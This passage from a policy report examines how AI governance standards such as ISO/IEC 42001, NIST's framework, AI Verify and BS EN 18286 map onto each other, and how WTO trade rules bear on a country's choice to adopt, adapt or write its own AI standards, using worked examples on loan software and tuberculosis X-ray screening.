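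The same check, 12.1, appears in the earlier table by IMDA and NIST (2023), next to an outcome called GOVERN 1. This outcome requires policies, processes, procedures and practices for managing AI risks to be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". The company's list of computers and staff might also help it achieve GOVERN 1, but check 12.1 is only one of 17 checks in that row, which come under nine headings, from transparency to fairness.

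NIST also hosts a crosswalk that maps its framework directly to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page appears to credit it to Microsoft. Readers can use the crosswalk to check the company's reasoning.

| Starting point | Destination | Match |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.4, on resources | AI Verify | Check 12.1 |
| NIST, GOVERN 1, on policies and processes | AI Verify | 17 checks, including 12.1 |
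| NIST, GOVERN 1.3 to 1.5, on setting, documenting and reviewing risk management | ISO/IEC 42001 | Parts of clauses 6.1 and 8, on assessing and treating risks |

The three rows for GOVERN 1.3 to 1.5 lead to clauses on risk assessment and treatment, not to the records of resources the company started with. Another part of GOVERN 1 may fit those records better, but IMDA and NIST matched check 12.1 to GOVERN 1 as a whole, so the company cannot tell which part they meant.

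Such a result can occur without anyone making a mistake, because matches between frameworks do not carry over from one crosswalk to the next. Suppose framework A requires a list of staff and a record of computing resources, framework B requires the record of computing resources and an approved AI policy, and framework C requires the policy and the minutes of a management review. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have nothing in common. A company that used two crosswalks in a row to get from A to C would wrongly conclude that its work on A already met some of C's requirements.

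### What a match proves

A match in the table records a judgement that two requirements overlap, which helps a company decide which of its documents to check first. The judgement is more reliable if the owners of both frameworks took part, as IMDA and NIST did, since each knows what its own text is supposed to mean. Even so, a company that meets one requirement may not meet the other.

One reason is that similar words can call for different evidence. The control on "AI roles and responsibilities" in ISO/IEC 42001 resembles NIST's GOVERN 2, on accountability. The loan company could show an auditor a chart that names its head of lending as responsible for the software. GOVERN 2 also requires the people in charge to be empowered and trained, and the chart does not show whether the head of lending knows how to read a test report or has the authority to switch off the software. ISO/IEC 42001 covers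 competence separately, in clause 7, so the company may have the missing evidence in a different file.

The assessor can also differ. To certify the company, an outside auditor interviews staff and samples records, but the company can answer the questions in AI Verify's process checks itself. Two identical answers in a crosswalk can therefore reflect very different amounts of checking, and a customer who sees only the crosswalk cannot tell how much checking each answer received.

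Definitions can also differ. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which matches AI Verify to NIST's profile for generative AI, notes that "risk" in the profile includes benefits as well as harms. In the EU's AI Act, the word covers only harm. If the loan company matched its risk register to the Act by searching for the word "risk", it might wrongly count an entry about winning new customers as a risk under the Act.

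Crosswalks also go out of date. The one between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 uses the final draft of the ISO/IEC standard, not the published version. The comparison in the table above assumes that check 12.1 did not change between the two AI Verify crosswalks, which came out in October 2023 and June 2024.

Crosswalks would be more useful if they marked each match as full or partial, gave the editions, and listed the evidence that each side requires. For the control on roles, for example, the entry could read "partial: add proof of training and authority". Such crosswalks would take much longer to write, and the people writing them would have to agree on what counts as enough evidence, but the company would know what work it still has to do.

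### The British edition of a European standard

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. It relies on existing laws and regulators for areas such as data protection, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the government planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement on AI safeguards before introducing a dedicated law. Yet in July 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS EN 18286:2026, the British edition of the quality management standard for the EU's AI Act.

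BSI had to publish the standard because BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC. After Brexit it no longer met the membership conditions, so the two organisations created new categories, which were to start in January 2022. According to KAN's *New CEN and CENELEC membership concept*, BSI would become a "Yellow-type" member, a category for standards bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU on regulatory convergence and on compatibility with the essential rules of the single market. CEN-CENELEC (2021) says that members in every category commit to adopting European standards unchanged and withdrawing national standards that conflict with them.

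Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a member normally has six months to give a new European standard the status of a national one. The member can publish the text or endorse it, but may not change the technical content or restrict how people use the standard. Germany's edition, DIN EN 18286, therefore contains the same requirements as the British one, in German.

Once work on a European standard has started, members may not publish a new national standard on the same subject that could endanger the European project, a rule known as standstill. BSI could not have published a competing British standard while JTC 21 was writing EN 18286. The British government could still write a different method into law, because the rule binds BSI, not the government. If national rules prevented BSI from adopting a European standard, BSI would have to do everything in its power to get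 them changed.

CEN members are exempt from adopting a standard in only one case. When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN counts the votes of all members and, separately, those of members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. To pass a count, the standard needs 55 percent of the votes, from countries with at least 65 percent of the population of those voting. If it passes the EEA count but not the full count, members from outside the EEA have to adopt it only if they voted for it.

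Suppose the EEA members represent 450 million people and the other members 170 million. If EEA members representing 390 million people vote in favour and everyone else votes against, support is 87 percent of the population in the EEA but only 63 percent overall. The standard passes if it also has at least 55 percent of the EEA votes, but BSI does not have to adopt it. If BSI alone voted against the standard, members representing about 89 percent of the population would support it, and BSI would have to publish it.

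BSI helped develop EN 18286. It says in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that British experts and experts from other national standards bodies led the work. The public could also comment on the draft, and BSI's page for it, *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence*, shows 27 comments.

### Who would use it in Britain

The most obvious users of EN 18286 in the UK are companies that sell high-risk AI in the EU. The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a company in Leeds would need a quality management system before it could supply loan software for this purpose to a bank in Dublin. If it follows EN 18286, it can benefit from the presumption of conformity in the EU, wherever it is based. BSI lists access to EU markets as one reason to use the standard, and expects legal, audit, quality and engineering teams to work with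 it.

BSI said in its launch announcement of 23 July that the standard already provided this presumption, although its staff had said in a webinar two days earlier that the Commission had not yet cited the standard. The announcement was therefore wrong until 14 October, and a company that relied on it in an EU tender before then would have claimed a legal benefit it did not have.

A company that sells only in Britain has less use for the standard. Naderi and colleagues checked which clauses an auditor could assess at a provider outside the Act's high-risk rules. They found about 47 percent fully assessable and another 37 percent assessable with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 percent or so, including the strategy for complying with the Act, do not apply to such a provider. ISO/IEC 42001 would be simpler for a company that sells only in Britain because it does not depend on EU law.

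### How the AI Security Institute tests models

The British government assesses the most advanced AI models without a formal standard. The AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, designs its own evaluations and runs them on models that companies share with it, often before release. It mainly tests large language models, covering several fields that matter for security, including cyberattacks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

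In a 2024 statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute called safety testing of advanced AI "a nascent science". It said that it publishes only some of its findings and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results. This approach is almost the opposite of the one behind EN 18286.

| | BS EN 18286 | The Institute's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
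| Subject | How a provider manages the quality of its AI systems | What the most advanced models can do |
| Method | Anyone can buy the text | Details are confidential |
| Assessor | Usually the provider itself, sometimes a notified body | Government researchers |
| Changes | A new edition or amendment, after a vote | Whenever the Institute sees a need |
| Legal duty in the UK | None | None |

Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training for the test, which companies can do under China's standard. But if the Institute finds a model dangerous and its developer disagrees, outsiders cannot repeat the test to see who is right. The Institute has reduced this problem by sharing some of its tools and by agreeing on common practices with the other institutes in its international network. Neither step requires it to reveal the questions.

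Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. They also warn that the Institute's access to models is under threat, because it depends on companies' goodwill and has no legal power to make them share. Developers that expect a bad result have the strongest reason to refuse access.

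The government began seeking such a power in October 2026, when it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The clause would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. This could settle who gets to test a model, but it would not determine what counts as a bad result.

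The Institute wants to move towards common methods. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it proposes to work with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", but says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Developing practices before formal standards makes sense while methods are still changing, and Singapore's starter kit shows that a government's own tests can become part of an international standard.

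Such a standard would probably still lack acceptance thresholds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons committee report, lists ten gaps in the UK's AI safety rules, starting with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. Suppose the Institute found that a model could take over a small company's network in 30 out of 100 attempts, and the developer considered that acceptable. The Institute is not a regulator, and no British rule sets a limit on that success rate. The committee argues that the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision.

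## Whether a country should adopt, adapt or write its own standards

Trade law limits the choice of standards for the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) is meant to stop governments from using product rules as hidden import restrictions. Article 2.4 requires governments to base mandatory product rules on relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, unless these would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective. Article 5.4 contains a similar duty for conformity assessment.

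Governments that follow an international standard also gain some legal protection. If a rule based on the standard serves an objective that the agreement lists, such as health or safety, Article 2.5 creates a presumption that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Fundamental rights are not on the list. They could still count as a legitimate objective, because the list is open, but a rule protecting them would not have this presumption.

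### The sardine case

The leading ruling on Article 2.4 concerns the labelling of sardines. Under a European Community regulation, companies could sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. Peru wanted to sell another, *Sardinops sagax*, under that name. An international food standard, Codex Stan 94, allowed sellers to call 20 other species sardines if they added a qualifier such as a country or region, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled in its favour.

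The Community argued that it had used the Codex standard as a basis for its rule because the rule included the standard's clause on *Sardina pilchardus*. The judges replied that a government must use all the relevant parts of a standard. They said that a rule must have "a very strong and very close relationship" with a standard to be based on it. They did not define this relationship in general, but held that a rule cannot be based on a standard it contradicts.

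Peru also had to prove that the Codex standard was effective (able to achieve the Community's objectives) and appropriate (suited to them). The objectives were market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. The Codex names could have misled Europeans if they had understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. But the evidence did not establish that consumers in most member states understood the word this way, so Peru won on this point too.

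Two other findings matter for AI. An international standard can count under Article 2.4 even if its committee did not reach consensus. The article also applies to laws already in force, so a government cannot avoid it by legislating before the international committee has finished.

### Europe's choice under the same test

No WTO ruling has dealt with the EU's decision to write EN 18286 instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. If another country complained about the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act, the comparison with the sardine case might look like this:

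| Question | Sardines | Quality management for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a mandatory rule for a product? | Yes, on the name | Probably, though Article 17 regulates the provider more than the product |
| Is there a relevant international standard? | Codex Stan 94 | ISO/IEC 42001, at least in part |
| Is the standard a basis for the rule? | No, the two contradict each other | Doubtful |
| Is the standard effective and appropriate? | Yes | Probably not by itself |

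In *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act*, Ko (2026) argues that the Act meets the TBT Agreement's definition of a technical regulation, meaning a mandatory product rule. Ko, a South Korean trade official writing in a personal capacity, points out that the EU itself notified the WTO of the proposed Act under the agreement in 2021.

A complainant could also argue that the texts contradict each other. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out a listed control on testing if it can justify this, whereas Article 17 always requires test procedures. The sardine case likewise involved a law that prohibited something the standard allowed. The EU could answer that a company can follow both texts.

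The EU has a better defence on the last question. The complainant would have to prove that ISO/IEC 42001 can achieve the Act's objectives, even though the standard has no rules on reporting serious incidents to the authorities and lets each company set its own limits. But this defence does not cover ISO clauses that do meet those objectives, such as those on keeping documents up to date, and the EU would need another reason for not using them. Article 2.4 therefore favours adopting the usable parts of a standard rather than rejecting all of it.

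Ko sees a greater risk for the EU if the Commission decided that international standards protected fundamental rights too weakly and imposed its own common specifications instead, which could conflict with Article 5.4. Conformity assessment must also be no stricter than necessary to give "adequate confidence" in a product. Requiring a new assessment after every small software update might break this rule, but too few assessments might not give adequate confidence.

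### AI as a service, and the limits of enforcement

Suppose a company makes software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. If it sells the software inside an X-ray machine, the machine is a good and the TBT Agreement applies. If hospitals upload their images to the company's servers, the software seems more like a service, and the agreement was written for goods. Soprana concludes that AI policies affecting trade in services fall under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has no equally strong duty to use international standards.

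Both treaties can apply to the same measure. According to Ko, the TBT Agreement might then cover only the physical part of a product, so a government could leave the online part out of its WTO notification. Other countries would see only some of the rules their exporters face. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers WTO rules ill-suited to judging the Act.

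WTO members have already argued about AI rules in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. China raised eight points about the proposed AI Act, including that its definition of AI was too broad. In 2022 China also objected to the requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", which it considered unrealistic for machine learning. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

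That looks like a success for the committee, which Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, describes as a unique forum where governments can review each other's AI rules early. But Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, thinks such complaints lead at most to secondary changes and that a legislature's internal debates matter more. The EU mostly explained its text to China and kept a broad definition.

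Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products raised in the committee up to the summer of 2025. All but one involved China, the EU or the United States, and smaller developing countries hardly took part. A country can also start a formal dispute, but the Appellate Body has not functioned since the end of the 2010s, so a government that loses can leave the matter unresolved by appealing. At present, countries can use Article 2.4 to argue for international standards but have little power to impose them on each other.

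### The case for adoption

The main economic argument for adopting international standards is that one assessment can then serve many markets. Suppose a full assessment of the X-ray software costs 150,000 euros and the company wants to sell in ten countries. If each country has its own standard, the company pays 1.5 million euros. That is half of annual sales for a company that sells 3 million euros a year, but only 0.5 percent for one that sells 300 million. A WTO report on AI and trade also warned that fragmented rules may particularly affect smaller businesses, according to eTrade for all's *New report examines how artificial intelligence may shape future of international trade*.

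The saving is only possible if the other nine countries accept the assessment. Even if they all adopt the same standard, they could still require a local laboratory to repeat it.

The size of the savings in practice is also unclear. Li and Stephenson (2026), who work on trade at the World Economic Forum, list differences in AI regulation among the biggest new barriers to trade in services, but this ranking does not measure how much those differences cost. WTO economists simulated several scenarios of how far poorer economies catch up in technology and found that AI could raise global trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, through lower trade costs, more trade in AI services and higher productivity. This is the effect of AI as a whole, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of it depends on common standards. Researchers could estimate that share by comparing exports of similar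 AI products to countries that did and did not adopt the same standard, before and after adoption.

Supporters of adoption also expect it to make test results comparable. A hospital choosing between X-ray programs from Brazil and Japan could compare their error rates if both companies had used the same test. This is a strong argument for adopting common test methods but a much weaker one for adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because two companies can conform to that standard with different tests and different limits.

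Small states have another reason to adopt existing standards, since they may not have enough specialists to write their own. JTC 21 alone had 35 AI standards under development in July 2026, and a country with 20 experts in testing AI could staff little of that work. It would still need some of those experts to judge whether a foreign standard suits its hospitals, which takes far less work than writing one, and to check the laboratories that use it.

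Writing separate standards also takes time. The American think tank ITIF complained in *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023) that the EU had ordered its own AI standards although ISO and IEC had been working on the subject for years, and called the two-year deadline unworkable. ITIF was right about the deadline. But the EU could not simply have adopted a finished text, because ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42001 until December 2023, seven months after the Commission's first request. That standard would not have supplied the missing rules on incidents either.

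### The case for adapting or writing separately

An international standard may assess the wrong thing. A health ministry that wants to know how many tuberculosis cases a program misses cannot learn this from a certificate that the company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. This is a good reason not to rely on that standard alone, but it does not justify rejecting other international standards, such as those on testing.

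A more general objection is that acceptable risk is a political choice. Ko contrasts AI with electrical products, whose standards specify physical quantities such as voltage. The main risks of AI include bias and loss of privacy, and countries with different cultures and politics find it hard to agree on them.

Even a purely medical threshold can reasonably differ between countries. Suppose the X-ray software finds 90 percent of people with tuberculosis and correctly clears 95 percent of people without it. Two countries each screen 100,000 people:

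| | Country with much tuberculosis | Country with little |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 20 |
| Cases found | 900 | 18 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,999 |
| False alarms per case found | 5.5 | 278 |

The first country might accept the software, especially if it has few doctors who can read X-rays. The second might require a much lower rate of false alarms, because follow-up tests would worry thousands of healthy people to find 18 sick ones. If an international committee set one limit for both countries, it would suit at least one of them badly.

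Supporters of adoption can reply that ISO/IEC 42001 does not set such limits, so a country that adopts it keeps all of its power to decide. That is true, but adoption does not ensure that the government will set a limit, and if it doesn't, each company will choose its own.

Languages and laws also differ between countries. A chatbot that is safe in English may give dangerous advice in Swahili, and an error rate measured in one language is a poor guide to the rate in the other. A common standard could deal with this by requiring tests in every language in which the company offers the product. Each country would supply its own questions, but the test method would stay the same.

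Legal differences are harder to accommodate, particularly for fundamental rights. As Gornet and Maxwell observe, before the AI Act nobody had used harmonised standards to show compliance with such rights, so even Europe had no proven text to offer other countries. A separate national standard can follow the wording of a country's discrimination law, but it can also repeat that law's gaps, and a foreign supplier would have to study it from scratch.

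National security may limit what governments share. The UK's AI Security Institute already keeps the details of its tests confidential. A government could publish its method and show its test questions only to allies, but then other countries could not check the results.

Security can also be a pretext. According to Lachmann, India argued in the WTO committee that some of its rules fell outside the TBT Agreement because they served national security. The United States answered that the agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective, so it covers such rules, and they must not restrict trade more than necessary. Lachmann finds that governments discuss such measures so little that security has almost become an informal exception in practice.

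### Who shapes the international text

Adopting a standard is more attractive to a country that had a say in writing it. In 2024, SC 42 had 40 participating members and 25 observers, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a working paper from the World Trade Institute in Bern. The paper reports limited representation from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. The TBT committee's principles for international standards include openness to all WTO members, but a country that joins still needs money for its experts' time and travel.

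Who takes part in writing a standard could affect what it requires. Suppose a standard for X-ray software required a radiologist to review every image that the software flags. That might be routine in Berlin but impossible in a rural district without a radiologist, where a nurse has to decide whom to send to the nearest hospital. If nobody from such a district is involved, the committee may not notice the problem.

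The major powers work hard to influence standards. The American standards institute leads SC 42. The United States has long complained that Europe has too much weight in ISO, where each national body has one vote, and that the agreements with CEN and CENELEC put European drafts on a fast track before others can contribute. According to the European Commission, the EU's StandICT programme has given more than 900 European experts over 7 million euros, an average of nearly 8,000 euros each, partly so that they could take leading roles in international standards bodies.

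China wants to lead in technical standards for AI by 2035 and has sought senior posts for its officials in international standards bodies. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* adds that China has signed more than 100 bilateral agreements on standards, mostly with countries in the Global South. The Chinese government directs this work, while Western countries usually let companies and industry associations lead. Large firms can pay staff to spend years drafting standards, as they do in JTC 21, so giving each country a vote does not give the people affected by AI an equal voice.

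These are reasons for a poorer country to read an international standard critically, but writing its own may not be realistic. If it lacks the experts to write one, it will probably end up with a text from Brussels, Washington or Beijing on which it had no vote, whereas it can at least have a vote in SC 42. It could use its few experts best by joining neighbouring countries to comment on the two or three drafts that matter most to them, such as those on testing in less common languages.

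### Adopting only part of a standard

A country can also adopt the international vocabulary and test methods but set its own thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai recommend something similar for Europe. They think it should import global clauses where possible and write its own precise clauses where EU law has no international counterpart.

One test of the X-ray software could serve two countries with different requirements. Most such programs give each image a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which the program raises an alarm. A higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more sick people. A laboratory tests the software at two cut-offs on 1,000 X-rays from people with tuberculosis and 1,000 from people without it. The country where tuberculosis is common requires the software to find at least 90 percent of cases and clear at least 90 percent of people without the disease.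 The other country requires at least 80 percent and 99 percent, respectively.

| Cut-off | Cases found | Healthy people cleared | Country with much tuberculosis | Country with little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93 percent | 96 percent | Pass | Fail |
| High | 84 percent | 99.2 percent | Fail | Pass |

The company can sell the same software in both countries with different settings, and it pays for only one test. If the two countries use different X-ray machines, each might ask for extra local images. This approach also fits Article 2.4, because both countries use the relevant parts of the standard and depart from it only where their objectives differ.

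The main weakness of adopting international standards is that the test methods for AI are still unfinished or very general. What countries can adopt today mostly covers vocabulary and management. For example, SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that China's working group for basic AI standards had adopted two key SC 42 texts, one on terminology and one on management systems. The same group had led the work on six published international standards, so a country can borrow from SC 42 and influence it at the same time. But China set its own pass rates for the content of generative AI.

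A country could also publish the complete international text with a national annex. The annex could name the authority to which a company must report incidents, match the clauses to national law and set a maximum error rate. A foreign supplier would then quickly see what it has to do beyond meeting the international standard.

However, annexes can grow. If ten countries each add 30 requirements, the X-ray company has 300 to study, even though all ten countries claim to use the same standard. A country could limit the problem by giving a reason for each addition and removing it when the next international edition makes it unnecessary. An annex also doesn't help if the main text permits something that national law forbids. The country then has to change the text itself and say that it has done so.

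### Accepting foreign test results

Even if two countries use identical standards, the X-ray company still needs a second test unless the importing country accepts the first. Under Article 6 of the TBT Agreement, governments should accept the results of other members' conformity assessment if they are satisfied that the procedures, even when different from their own, give equivalent assurance. The article encourages governments to conclude mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

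In the simplest kind of agreement, a laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules. The two countries can therefore keep different thresholds, but they need to settle several things:

- which products and legal requirements the agreement covers
- a test method precise enough for laboratories in both countries to get similar results
- how each country will verify that the other's laboratories are competent and independent, usually through accreditation
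- a legal duty for the importing country's authority to accept their reports
- how to exchange information about incidents and exclude a laboratory that does poor work

A crosswalk covers at most part of the first point. It can show that two frameworks both include a robustness test, but not whether a laboratory in Singapore ran the test properly, and it does not oblige an official in Canada to accept the result.

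Frequent software updates make mutual recognition harder for AI, because a test report applies only to the version tested. The countries would have to agree which updates need a new test, or recognise an update plan that the laboratory approved in advance. They would also need to identify versions in the same way, so an inspector could match the software in a hospital to the report.

Trade agreements have hardly begun to deal with this. In 2024, five had provisions specifically on AI, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*. Most of these provisions encourage cooperation on trustworthy AI. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore goes furthest, covering technical standards and opportunities for joint testing. Joint testing is a sensible start because the two governments can find out whether their laboratories get the same results before they promise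 to accept each other's.

The number of agreements could also become a problem. Ten countries would need 45 bilateral agreements to recognise each other's results, or one joint agreement. A joint agreement takes longer to negotiate, and its members have to trust the weakest laboratory in the group.

A small country that imports most of its AI can accept reports from selected foreign laboratories on its own initiative. It can apply its own thresholds to the results and spend its limited budget on tests that nobody abroad will do, such as those in its own language. Its exporters would gain nothing, because other countries would not have to accept its reports in return. It would also depend on the foreign laboratories to tell it when a product fails, so it should accept reports only from laboratories that agree to do so.
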